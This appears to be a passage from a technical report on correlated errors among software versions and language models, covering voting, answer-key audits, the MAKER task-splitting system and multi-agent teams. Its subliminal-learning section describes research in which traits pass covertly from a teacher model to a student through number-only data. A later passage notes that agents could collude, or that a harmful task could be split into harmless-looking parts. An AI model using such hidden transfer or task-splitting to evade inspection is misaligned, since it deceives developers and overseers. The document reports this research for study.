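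Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha examined in 2001 how a project should use its limited time, and found that one reliable version was almost always better than three with a vote. The disagreement is largely about how much extra effort can improve the reliability of a single program, which the voting experiments did not measure. Also in 2001, Littlewood and colleagues wrote that diversity clearly brings some gain over a single version, but that engineers disagreed about how much.

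### Programs by AI coding agents

Both Hatton and Sha assumed that each version is expensive to write, but AI has largely removed that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time using coding agents, which write, run and correct programs by themselves. They used 23 models in five agent products, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. Each model attempted the anti-missile program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, working from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program.

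In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the failures had been independent. For the students' programs, the ratio was ten. The lower ratio is weak evidence that the AI programs fail more independently, because the worst program failed so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Without it, the expected number would be about 31, and the observed number would hardly change. Using different languages did not make the programs fail on different inputs. Within each language, programs failed together on 419 inputs.

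The most common fault was in two of the 15 conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs found the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Another fault arose because the specification doesn't make clear which of two angles to compare with a threshold. The choice affects the result only when the arithmetic is rounded. Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weak points in the specification. That explanation fits the angle fault better than the circle fault, because the circle condition seems clear and the mathematics is easy to get wrong.

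Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible trios of programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

They do not break the improvement down by fault, but their totals fit a simple explanation exactly. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs share a fault that strikes on 419 inputs, two others share a fault that strikes on 10, and no other failure occurs in more than one program. A trio then fails only if at least two of its members share a fault. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k programs from n, the number of trios with at least two of the 18 is

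C(18, 3) + C(18, 2) × 30 = 816 + 4,590 = 5,406.

Another 46 trios contain both of the programs with the rarer fault. The total is 5,452, exactly the number of trios that failed at least once. The mean number of failures per trio is

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99,

which is also the published figure. The same assumptions show how much each kind of failure contributed.

| Kind of failure | Mean failures per million, single program | Mean failures per million, vote of three |
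|---|---|---|
| Fault shared by 18 programs | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| Fault shared by 2 programs | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Failures that occur in one program only | 229.9 | 0 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting eliminated the unshared failures, nearly all of which came from the one very bad program, but it cut failures from the widely shared fault by only a sixth. Adding more programs to the vote would not have helped much, because 18 in 48 programs had that fault, which is not far below the one-half at which voting stops helping. By the same arithmetic, a vote of five would still fail 111 times in a million.

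Simpler measures would have done nearly as well or better. Discarding the worst program would have left the other 47 with a mean of 173. None of the 11 admitted programs that OpenAI's Codex wrote failed at all, although nobody could have known this before the million tests. The 200 entry tests were too few to find the common fault, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing all 200.

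### How much it helps to use different models

Ron and colleagues studied one problem and had each model write one program per language, so they could not measure how much a mixture of models gains over repeated attempts by one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 programming contest problems in five languages. They used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, two-thirds of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

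Reliability here means the share of cases in which a program, or a majority of several programs, passes every test for a problem. It rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Five programs achieved 44% of the gain that Nogueira and colleagues calculated would occur if failures fell on the tests at random, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. The reliability levels are harder to interpret because, by the researchers' own counts, only about two-thirds of the admitted programs passed every test.

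Changing the model mattered much more than changing the language or the prompt. Five programs written from the same kind of prompt achieved 0.42 of the possible gain, and mixing the prompts raised this only to 0.44, so asking one model to be creative is a poor substitute for using another model. The gain also depended on which models were paired. Five programs from the two least similar models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain, while voting made the results worse for one pair of weak models.

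No mixture was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS reached 0.98 by itself, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. This is consistent with the theory, because adding weaker models to a vote can lower its reliability more than their different errors raise it. None of the twelve models was among the largest then available, so the reliability figures are out of date. It is less clear that the pattern is out of date, because although the stronger models failed on more distinctive inputs than the weak ones did, repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

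The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs made the same mistake of judging whether regions of a grid were connected from totals such as its height and width, without looking at the layout. The 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, so a developer who compared only the test results would have thought them much more different than they were.

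Each problem had a precise specification and a single correct answer. Nogueira and colleagues consider this a best case for independence, because models could also misread vague requirements in the same way. That is plausible, but the reactor teams in England, Norway and Finland mostly misread their requirements in different ways.

### Pairing human and AI programs

A model might differ more from a person than from another model. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, took thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were widely used. They had 14 models write programs for the same three problems, then paired programs so that a pair fails only if both programs fail on the same input.

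They measured the gain as the average failure rate of single programs divided by the average failure rate of pairs. To compare sources fairly, they removed the least reliable programs from each pool until the pools had the same average failure rate. The table gives two of their comparisons. The last column shows the gain that independent failures would produce, which is one divided by the failure rate.

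| Problem | Failure rate of single programs | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest number sequence in a range ("3n+1") | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Divisibility of factorials ("Factovisors") | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best in both cases. On the first problem they failed together about as often as independent programs would, and in some of the pools less often, which Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. On the second problem, a mixed pair failed about 250 times as often as an independent pair would have, so the 407-fold gain is much less impressive than it sounds. Such large gains are also unreliable, because they depend on a handful of faulty programs. A program that fails any of 5,000 tests has a failure rate of at least 1 in 5,000, so a pool that averages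 1 in 100,000 must consist almost entirely of programs that passed every test. In one comparison the gain from pairing human programs with those of small models was 2.9 million-fold, a figure that Almeida and colleagues themselves call deceptive.

In the first problem, programs must find the longest sequence that starts from any number between i and j. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of those by commercial models. The tests covered every i from 1 to 100 and every j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of these combinations. Many people had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. The commercial models may have avoided this mistake because the problem was in their training data, since it has been discussed online for years. If so, pairing them with people would help less on a new problem.

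On the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, the models did much worse than people. More than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed each of 98 of the 99 tests. Almeida and colleagues suggest that many of the programs used the right method but not the exact output format the answer key required. When many models misread the same formatting rule, a vote among them returns the wrong format.

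An assistant that has to return one answer can still use such a pair by raising an alarm when the two programs disagree. The rate of silent failures is then at most the pair's failure rate.

### From programs to direct answers

In all these experiments, people or models wrote a program once, and the program then handled every input. In most compound systems, the models answer each request themselves. The insurer could have coding agents write a program that calculates payments, instead of asking a specialist model to calculate each one. The results on AI-written programs would then apply fairly directly to that work, including the warning about shared faults. In Ron and colleagues' pool, if one program has the common fault, a second program drawn at random has it too 36% of the time. When both have it, comparing them would probably not reveal it.

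Hard inputs, unclear instructions and error masking should also cause coincident failures in direct answers, because they don't depend on whether a model writes code or a letter. In the insurer's assistant, the policy document takes the place of the shared specification.

The size of the effect does not carry over to models that fail much more often than the students' programs did. Two parts that each fail at rate p can fail together at most 1/p times as often as they would if their failures were independent. That limit is about 1,400 for the students' programs, which failed 0.07% of the time, but only five for two models that each get 20% of questions wrong. Such models therefore cannot show a tenfold excess like Knight and Leveson's, and a threefold excess would mean that they make most of their errors on the same questions.

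Direct answers are also much harder to test. Knight and Leveson could run a million inputs because a reference program supplied the correct results, but someone has to work out the right answer to each question about a hotel bill. About two times in three, a test of 1,000 questions would miss a fault as rare as the one that 18 of the AI programs shared.

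## Measurements of how often language models err on the same questions

Hundreds of language models have taken the same public tests, so researchers can compare their errors on a scale that was never possible with separately written programs. A serious weakness of these comparisons is that most of the tests rely on an answer key written by people and on grading by a program or another model, whereas Knight and Leveson could check every result against a heavily tested reference program. If the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly appear to fail on the same question.

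### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science. They took the answers from two public rankings, Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 four-option questions) and one by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

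When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than they would have by chance.

A vote or comparison can fail silently when models give the same wrong answer. But random choice is a low baseline for judging how often wrong answers match. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so people who don't know the answer would also agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

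The same researchers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. For two average models from different companies, the deviations from these human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

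Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Much of that correlation is unavoidable. Even perfect forecasters would have highly correlated errors, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, they are all wrong by a wide margin in the same direction.

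### Weaker models overlap less but err more

Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture raised agreement on joint errors by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer by 6.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to their regression, two Helm models from different companies that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on about 74% of their joint errors, compared with 52% for two that were both one standard deviation below.

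These percentages don't show how often both models are wrong in the first place, but the researchers published enough other figures to estimate it. Let A be the share of all questions on which two models agree, and let a be the share on which they agree among questions that at least one gets wrong. If e is the share of questions that at least one gets wrong, then

A = (1 − e) + a × e, so e = (1 − A) / (1 − a).

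An average pair of Helm models gives the same answer on 69% of all questions (A = 0.69) and on 24% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong (a = 0.24). This implies that at least one model errs on about 41% of questions (e ≈ 0.41), and that the two give the same wrong answer on 0.24 × 0.41 = 9.8% of all questions. Their answers match on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, so both are wrong on about 16% of all questions. The table repeats the calculation for stronger and weaker pairs. The results are approximate because the regressions describe averages over many pairs.

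| Pair of Helm models from different companies | Each model wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 15% | 9% | 2% | 6.5% |
| Both average | 29% | 16% | 8% | 9.8% |
| Both one standard deviation below | 40% | 25% | 16% | 12.8% |

The two weaker models fail together about 1.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, compared with about four times for the two stronger models. A program that raised an alarm whenever the two models in a pair disagreed would catch about 68% of a weaker model's errors and 55% of a stronger model's. The weaker pair would still give the same wrong answer, with no alarm, about twice as often as the stronger pair, because it makes many more errors.

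Small models usually resemble the weaker pair on general exams. A specialist may be as accurate as a large model on the task it specializes in, but its errors may then be less unusual. In the Hugging Face data, the number of parameters had almost no effect on agreement once the regression took accuracy into account. The claim about specialists is an extrapolation, because Kim and colleagues did not test them on their own tasks. The models they tested are also old, and the error rates in the table are much higher than those of today's best models.

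Faulty answer keys could explain part of the increase in agreement with accuracy. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, each question has four options, and the models' true errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models with true error rates of 30% will appear to agree on 40% of their joint errors, slightly above chance. If their true error rates are 5%, they will appear to agree on 89%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both are ones that both answered correctly. Nobody knows how much this affected Kim and colleagues' figures, but it accounted for the main result of another study.

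### The questions that 67 models all failed

On June 15, 2026, the first version of *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* reported a test of 67 models from 21 providers, priced from $0.03 to $30 per million tokens (word fragments). Every model failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. That rate would have capped the accuracy of any router or vote of these models at 94.8%. It also looked like evidence of an industry-wide blind spot, because the correlations between models predicted that all of them would fail only about 2.3% of the problems.

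In September, an audit traced all 17 failures to problems with the evaluation. One was a truncated answer, and the other 16 were graded against reference answers that no response could match, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²". After correction, the share of MATH-500 questions that every model got wrong fell to zero, and most of the study's other joint failures also disappeared.

| Test | Questions all models failed, first version | After the audit |
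|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 |
| MATH-Hard, harder problems of the same kind | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| GPQA without the answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge, answered directly | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

There were also no questions on AIME, another mathematics competition, that every model got wrong. Some of the programming problems accept several correct outputs and needed special checkers. Most of the ten GPQA questions that every model seemed to get wrong made no sense without their answer options, such as those worded "which of the following". The corrected count covers only the 54 questions that passed a screen for this problem, and it still depends on the grading rule. If all five judge models must accept an answer, all the models fail the same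 four of the 54 questions. The one remaining MMLU-Pro question is also doubtful, because raters who did not know the results called it ambiguous.

The correction also removed most of the apparent benefit of routing on MATH-500. In the first version, the best single model scored 83.6%, and the best possible router would have scored 11.2 percentage points higher. After the audit, the best single model scored 98.8%, and the best possible router would add only 1.2 points. The 17 questions can account for only about five points of the 15-point increase in the best model's score, so the original evaluation must have marked many other correct answers wrong.

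As more models are compared, errors in the answer key become easier to mistake for a weakness the models share. Suppose no response can match the key on 2% of questions, and each model independently fails 20% of the rest. Two models will both be marked wrong on about 6% of questions, a third of them because of the key. Ten models will all be marked wrong on about 2%, almost always because of the key, since ten independent failures rarely coincide. No statistic computed from the grades can distinguish key errors from a shared weakness, but someone who reads the questions that every model failed often can. In engineering terms, the answer key is a common cause of failure in the evaluation, as an unclear specification was in the early experiments with programs.

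The corrected count of zero questions that every model gets wrong is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.9% for the set of 330 questions and up to about 5.4% for the set of 54. The count is for a pool of 67 models, and an assistant that can choose among only three small models will face more questions that all of them fail.

Random variation in answers can make a pool of models look more accurate than any router could be. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a certain question correctly. If they answer independently, at least one is right about 65% of the time, but a router that must choose one model beforehand is right only 10% of the time. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, measured this difference using 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 models. On GPQA, assuming independent answers,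 the chance that at least one model was right averaged 5.1 percentage points higher than the chance for the best model on each question. Other ways of grading the same answers raised the difference to as much as 6.6 points.

### Other evaluation errors that look like shared failure

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) reports evaluation problems in a much larger data set. Four Gemma 4 models of different sizes each answered 51,689 requests, and a language model graded the 206,756 answers. According to those grades, 17% of the requests were not fully solved by any of the four models.

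On general-knowledge exam questions, the judge accepted only 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although the model chose the correct letter in 82.1% of the answers that the grading program could read. The judge was also marking explanation and completeness. A length limit cut off 65% of the answers, and the program could not find a letter in 5% to 12% of them, depending on the model. The judge rejected every model's answer on 20.5% of the questions. The true all-wrong rate was probably lower, because the largest model alone was wrong on only 17.9% of the answers that the program could read.

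On medical questions, the judge overrated the larger models by accepting confident, well-written answers with the wrong letter. It put the share of questions that every model got wrong at 3.0%. Garg and Sagtani conclude that this is too low because the answer key gives 16.7%, but 16.7% is the largest model's own error rate. The smaller models may have answered many of those questions correctly, so the share that every model got wrong could be anywhere below 16.7%. Their data show that grading can distort this share, but not by how much.

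*Mind the Gap… or Not?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which language models appeared to do worse at school mathematics in some languages than in others. Most of the difference disappeared after the researchers corrected translation errors in the test and fixed how they extracted the models' answers.

The format of a test can cause errors that have little to do with its subject. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would explain. Such groups might reveal knowledge that several models lack. The strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It depended on a single very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. What remained after stricter scoring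 was barely detectable, and Ali linked it partly to that model and partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

### Two copies of one model in business tasks

All these studies compared existing models. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran an experiment in which they kept the first of two models the same and changed the second. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and method before collecting the main results. The three describe themselves as independent researchers, and one also lists an affiliation with Qualixar.

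The main experiment consisted of 18,000 missions, in which one model worked on a task and passed its output to a second. The tasks came from retail and finance, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code, not a language model, checked whether each model had met its requirements. The first model was always Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second was another copy of Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from Google, and each was used in 6,000 missions.

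| Second model | Fails when the first has failed | Fails when the first has succeeded | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 92% | 1.4% | 90% |
| Ministral, 8 billion (same company) | 97% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion (different company) | 87% | 6% | 79% |

The two copies of Mistral Small failed 39% and 37% of the time, so if their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of missions. They both failed on 36%. Replacing the second copy with a different model reduced the overlap, but using Gemma, from another company, did not reduce it further than using Mistral's own Ministral. Ministral's lower overlap is partly misleading because it is a weaker model that often failed alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared odds ratios, which are less sensitive to differences in model strength.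 An odds ratio divides the odds that the second model fails after the first fails by the odds that it fails after the first succeeds. It was 784 for the two copies, 131 for Ministral and 107 for Gemma, and the last two are within statistical error of each other.

The 90% figure does not isolate shared weaknesses, because the second model received the first one's output, and an error there could by itself make the second model fail. A smaller test in the same study suggests that this happened often. When Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, went first, Mistral Small's failure rate in second position fell from 37% to 6%.

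Another part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers gave each mission separately to three models that never saw one another's work, with about 1,300 missions per condition. Two copies of Mistral Small still failed together on 83% of the missions where either failed. Replacing one copy with Ministral reduced this to about 62%, and replacing it with Gemma reduced it to about 64%. These figures are more useful to a company deciding whether a second model would be a useful check. A second copy of the same model is a poor check, and a different model is a better one, though its failures are still far from independent of the first model's.

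The finding about vendors is much weaker than the finding about copies. The study used only one alternative model from the same company and one from another, and Bhardwaj and colleagues say this can't support a general policy on buying from several vendors. After seeing the results, they also decided to rely mainly on odds ratios, though the measure they had registered leads to the same conclusion about copies.

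All the models in the main experiment were small, failed more than a third of missions and could write only 160 tokens per answer. The same researchers wrote the requirements and the scoring code, so any rule that no short answer could satisfy would make any pair of models fail together. Such a rule would raise the overlap in every condition, but would not explain why the overlap was highest for two copies of the same model.

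### Specialists from the same base model or teacher

The insurer's specialists would probably be distinct but related models. Developers often make specialists by fine-tuning one base model, which means training it further on examples of each task. They may also use distillation, in which a small student model learns from the answers of a larger teacher. Either method can give all the specialists the same weakness.

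The Hugging Face ranking gives indirect evidence about shared base models. The same calculation as before suggests that an average pair with different architectures and developers fails together on about 60% of the questions that either gets wrong. This rises to about 66% for pairs with the same architecture, and to 73% for pairs that also share a developer. Users had fine-tuned many of the ranked models from a few well-known bases, but these are mostly general-purpose models. Specialists with very different training might fail together less often.

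Garg and Sagtani tested DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company, on some of the requests that all four Gemma models had failed. It solved 46.7% of the general-knowledge questions and 36.2% of the medical ones. This suggests that many of the joint failures came from weaknesses of the Gemma family rather than from impossible questions. However, the length limit had cut off many Gemma answers, so some of these questions may have needed only a shorter answer.

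A buyer can't always tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of the total. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A company that bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing, and could have discovered this only by comparing their answers.

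Nobody seems to have directly measured how often several specialists distilled from one teacher fail on the same inputs. The obvious way for them to inherit an error is through the training examples. If the teacher counts the arrival day as an extra hotel night, students that learn from its calculations will tend to do the same. The insurer's checker will probably approve the result if it learned from that teacher too.

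### Subliminal learning

Models can also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered and called subliminal learning. In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student on the rest. The student sometimes names cats far more often than before when asked about its favorite animal, although the teacher's data contained only numbers. If specialists could acquire faults this way, a developer who inspected the training data would find nothing wrong.

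Later work has made the effect look less robust. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers, but it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that came before a question. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions matched the ones in training, 13% when the researchers left them out, and 9% before any training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method had a meaningful effect in only one of four models and failed to transmit more complex ideas, such as the claim that AI is superior to humans.

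The effect probably depends on how closely teacher and student are related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to the student learning a particular shift in the teacher's internal activity, and finds that such shifts transfer less well between different models. Inheritance would therefore be most likely among specialists with the same base, though its strength can vary even there. In experiments with one very small model, Pythia-160M, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer ranging from weak to strong, depending on the teacher's fine-tuning settings.

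The dependence on LoRA is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is a common way to make specialists cheaply. However, these experiments transmitted simple preferences, such as a favorite animal, and not mistakes in calculating a payment. Wrong answers in the teacher's examples are a more likely source of shared faults. To look for such faults, the insurer can give the specialist and the checker the same few hundred claims and have a clerk work out the correct payments without seeing either model's answer. The insurer can then read every claim that both models got wrong.

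## Experiments on splitting a task into steps

Dividing a task into steps creates more places to fail, since every step has to be correct. But it also makes each step small enough that a system can repeat it with little compute and compare the answers. Which effect is larger depends on the task. In published experiments, one system completed a million steps without an error, while some teams of agents did far worse than a single agent.

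### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure. In earlier experiments, language models that worked out the whole solution by themselves did well only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

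MAKER calls a model separately for every move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. No call receives the full history of moves, so a long record can't degrade the model's answers.

MAKER repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins the new sequence. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair, the right answer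 wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If p = 0.99, raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a right decision by 99.

| Required lead k | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run of 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger to have the same chance of success. This works because the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one, two calls would rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the expected cost, by the researchers' formula, would be more than 10,000 times as high.

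For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. Its error rate on answers of normal length was around 1 in 1,000, so a lead of k = 3 was enough. Every move in the run was correct, and the run took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million calls. The researchers estimated that this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Using more expensive reasoning models would have raised the total cost even if they had never made a mistake.

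MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that discarding malformed answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had been equally hard, there should have been one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when long answers were allowed and a program repaired bad formatting.

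### When more votes make things worse

The method works only if, at every step, the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. Suppose at one step the model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. With k = 4, the right move wins that vote only 16% of the time, so the chance of a perfect run falls from 99% to 16%, however reliable the other million steps are. Raising k to 10 lowers the chance to less than 2%. Eckhardt and Lee had found the same limit for majority votes among programs.

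MAKER came closest to such a failure at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to decide. The model sometimes read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk for the top one and chose an illegal move. In the sample answers, this same move appears with two different versions of the resulting position. MAKER counts only exact matches, so the votes for the wrong move were split between the two versions. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples, but nobody has explained why this step was so much harder than others like it.

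A preliminary test could not have ruled out such steps. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. At 95% confidence, the model could still get up to 0.03% of steps wrong both times, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

A long vote is at least a warning, and an operator could have a person check any step that takes more than, say, ten votes. But a consistent error doesn't cause a long vote. If the insurer's first specialist reads a faint €142 as €412 nearly every time, the wrong amount will win by three votes to none, and the operator will get no warning.

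### Beyond tasks with a known plan

MAKER gave the model a strategy that leaves nothing to plan. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, separately from whether they can devise them. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, the company where most of the researchers work, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning as the next step.

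The puzzle is convenient in two other ways. The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure p on a sample before choosing the model and k, whereas the insurer would need a clerk to work out the answers for its sample. Identical moves are also easy to recognize, but two good letters to a customer will almost never match word for word.

In a smaller experiment, the models split the task themselves. Some agents proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but schools teach standard ways to break up a long multiplication, and it is much less clear whether models could find a reliable way to split up a disputed insurance claim.

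Meyerson and colleagues also expect extreme splitting to make AI safer. A model that sees only one small step is easier to confine and audit, and agents that work on a step independently have less opportunity to collude. This is plausible for MAKER, where each step passes only a move and a position to the next. But no model sees enough to notice that the task as a whole is going wrong, or that someone has split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

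MAKER's voters never read one another's messages, but agents in most teams do, which makes a team's reliability much harder to calculate. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses mathematics from error-correcting codes and finds that MAKER's structure fits its theory. The theory does not cover debate between agents, because their messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong".

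### Teams of agents on realistic tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of single agents with teams of agents. The researchers tested 260 configurations, which combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five designs and six sets of tasks. One design was a single agent. In another, several agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The other three added a coordinator, a debate among the agents, or both. Every design had the same tools and total budget for reasoning. The table shows average success rates for three of the designs.

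| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

All four kinds of team beat the single agent on financial analysis, by 57% to 81% in relative terms, but did worse on planning, by 39% to 70%. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

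The agents' records suggest why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study the news, another the company filings and a third the effects on operations, without waiting for one another. A typical planning task was to craft a wall from stone blocks. A single agent did this in three turns: it looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The team of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages among them used up part of the fixed budget.

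Towers of Hanoi is also strictly sequential, yet MAKER solved it perfectly. The two results are compatible because MAKER started with a complete plan, passed the exact state of the puzzle from each step to the next, and could make as many calls as it needed. The Minecraft teams had to work out a plan, describe their progress to one another in words, and stay within a budget that a single agent could use entirely on the task. The losses on planning are evidence against splitting such tasks under a tight budget, but they don't show much about splitting them when steps can be repeated many times.

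Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If this holds, teams will become less useful as models improve, and the models in the study are already old. But teams did not always help when single agents did badly. They gained little on web research and command-line tasks, where single agents did as badly as on financial analysis. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

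A preliminary result comes from 13 teams that mixed large and small models to do web research. Those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the strong model. Using strong models for the subtasks mattered more than using one as the coordinator. Many compound systems instead use a large model to plan and small ones to carry out the steps. That worked well in Kasnesis and colleagues' study of a home-automation system, probably because steps such as switching on a lamp are much easier than web research.

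### What the 17-fold error figure measures

The best-known result from the scaling study is that separate agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. These factors are not ratios of failure rates. The single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often.

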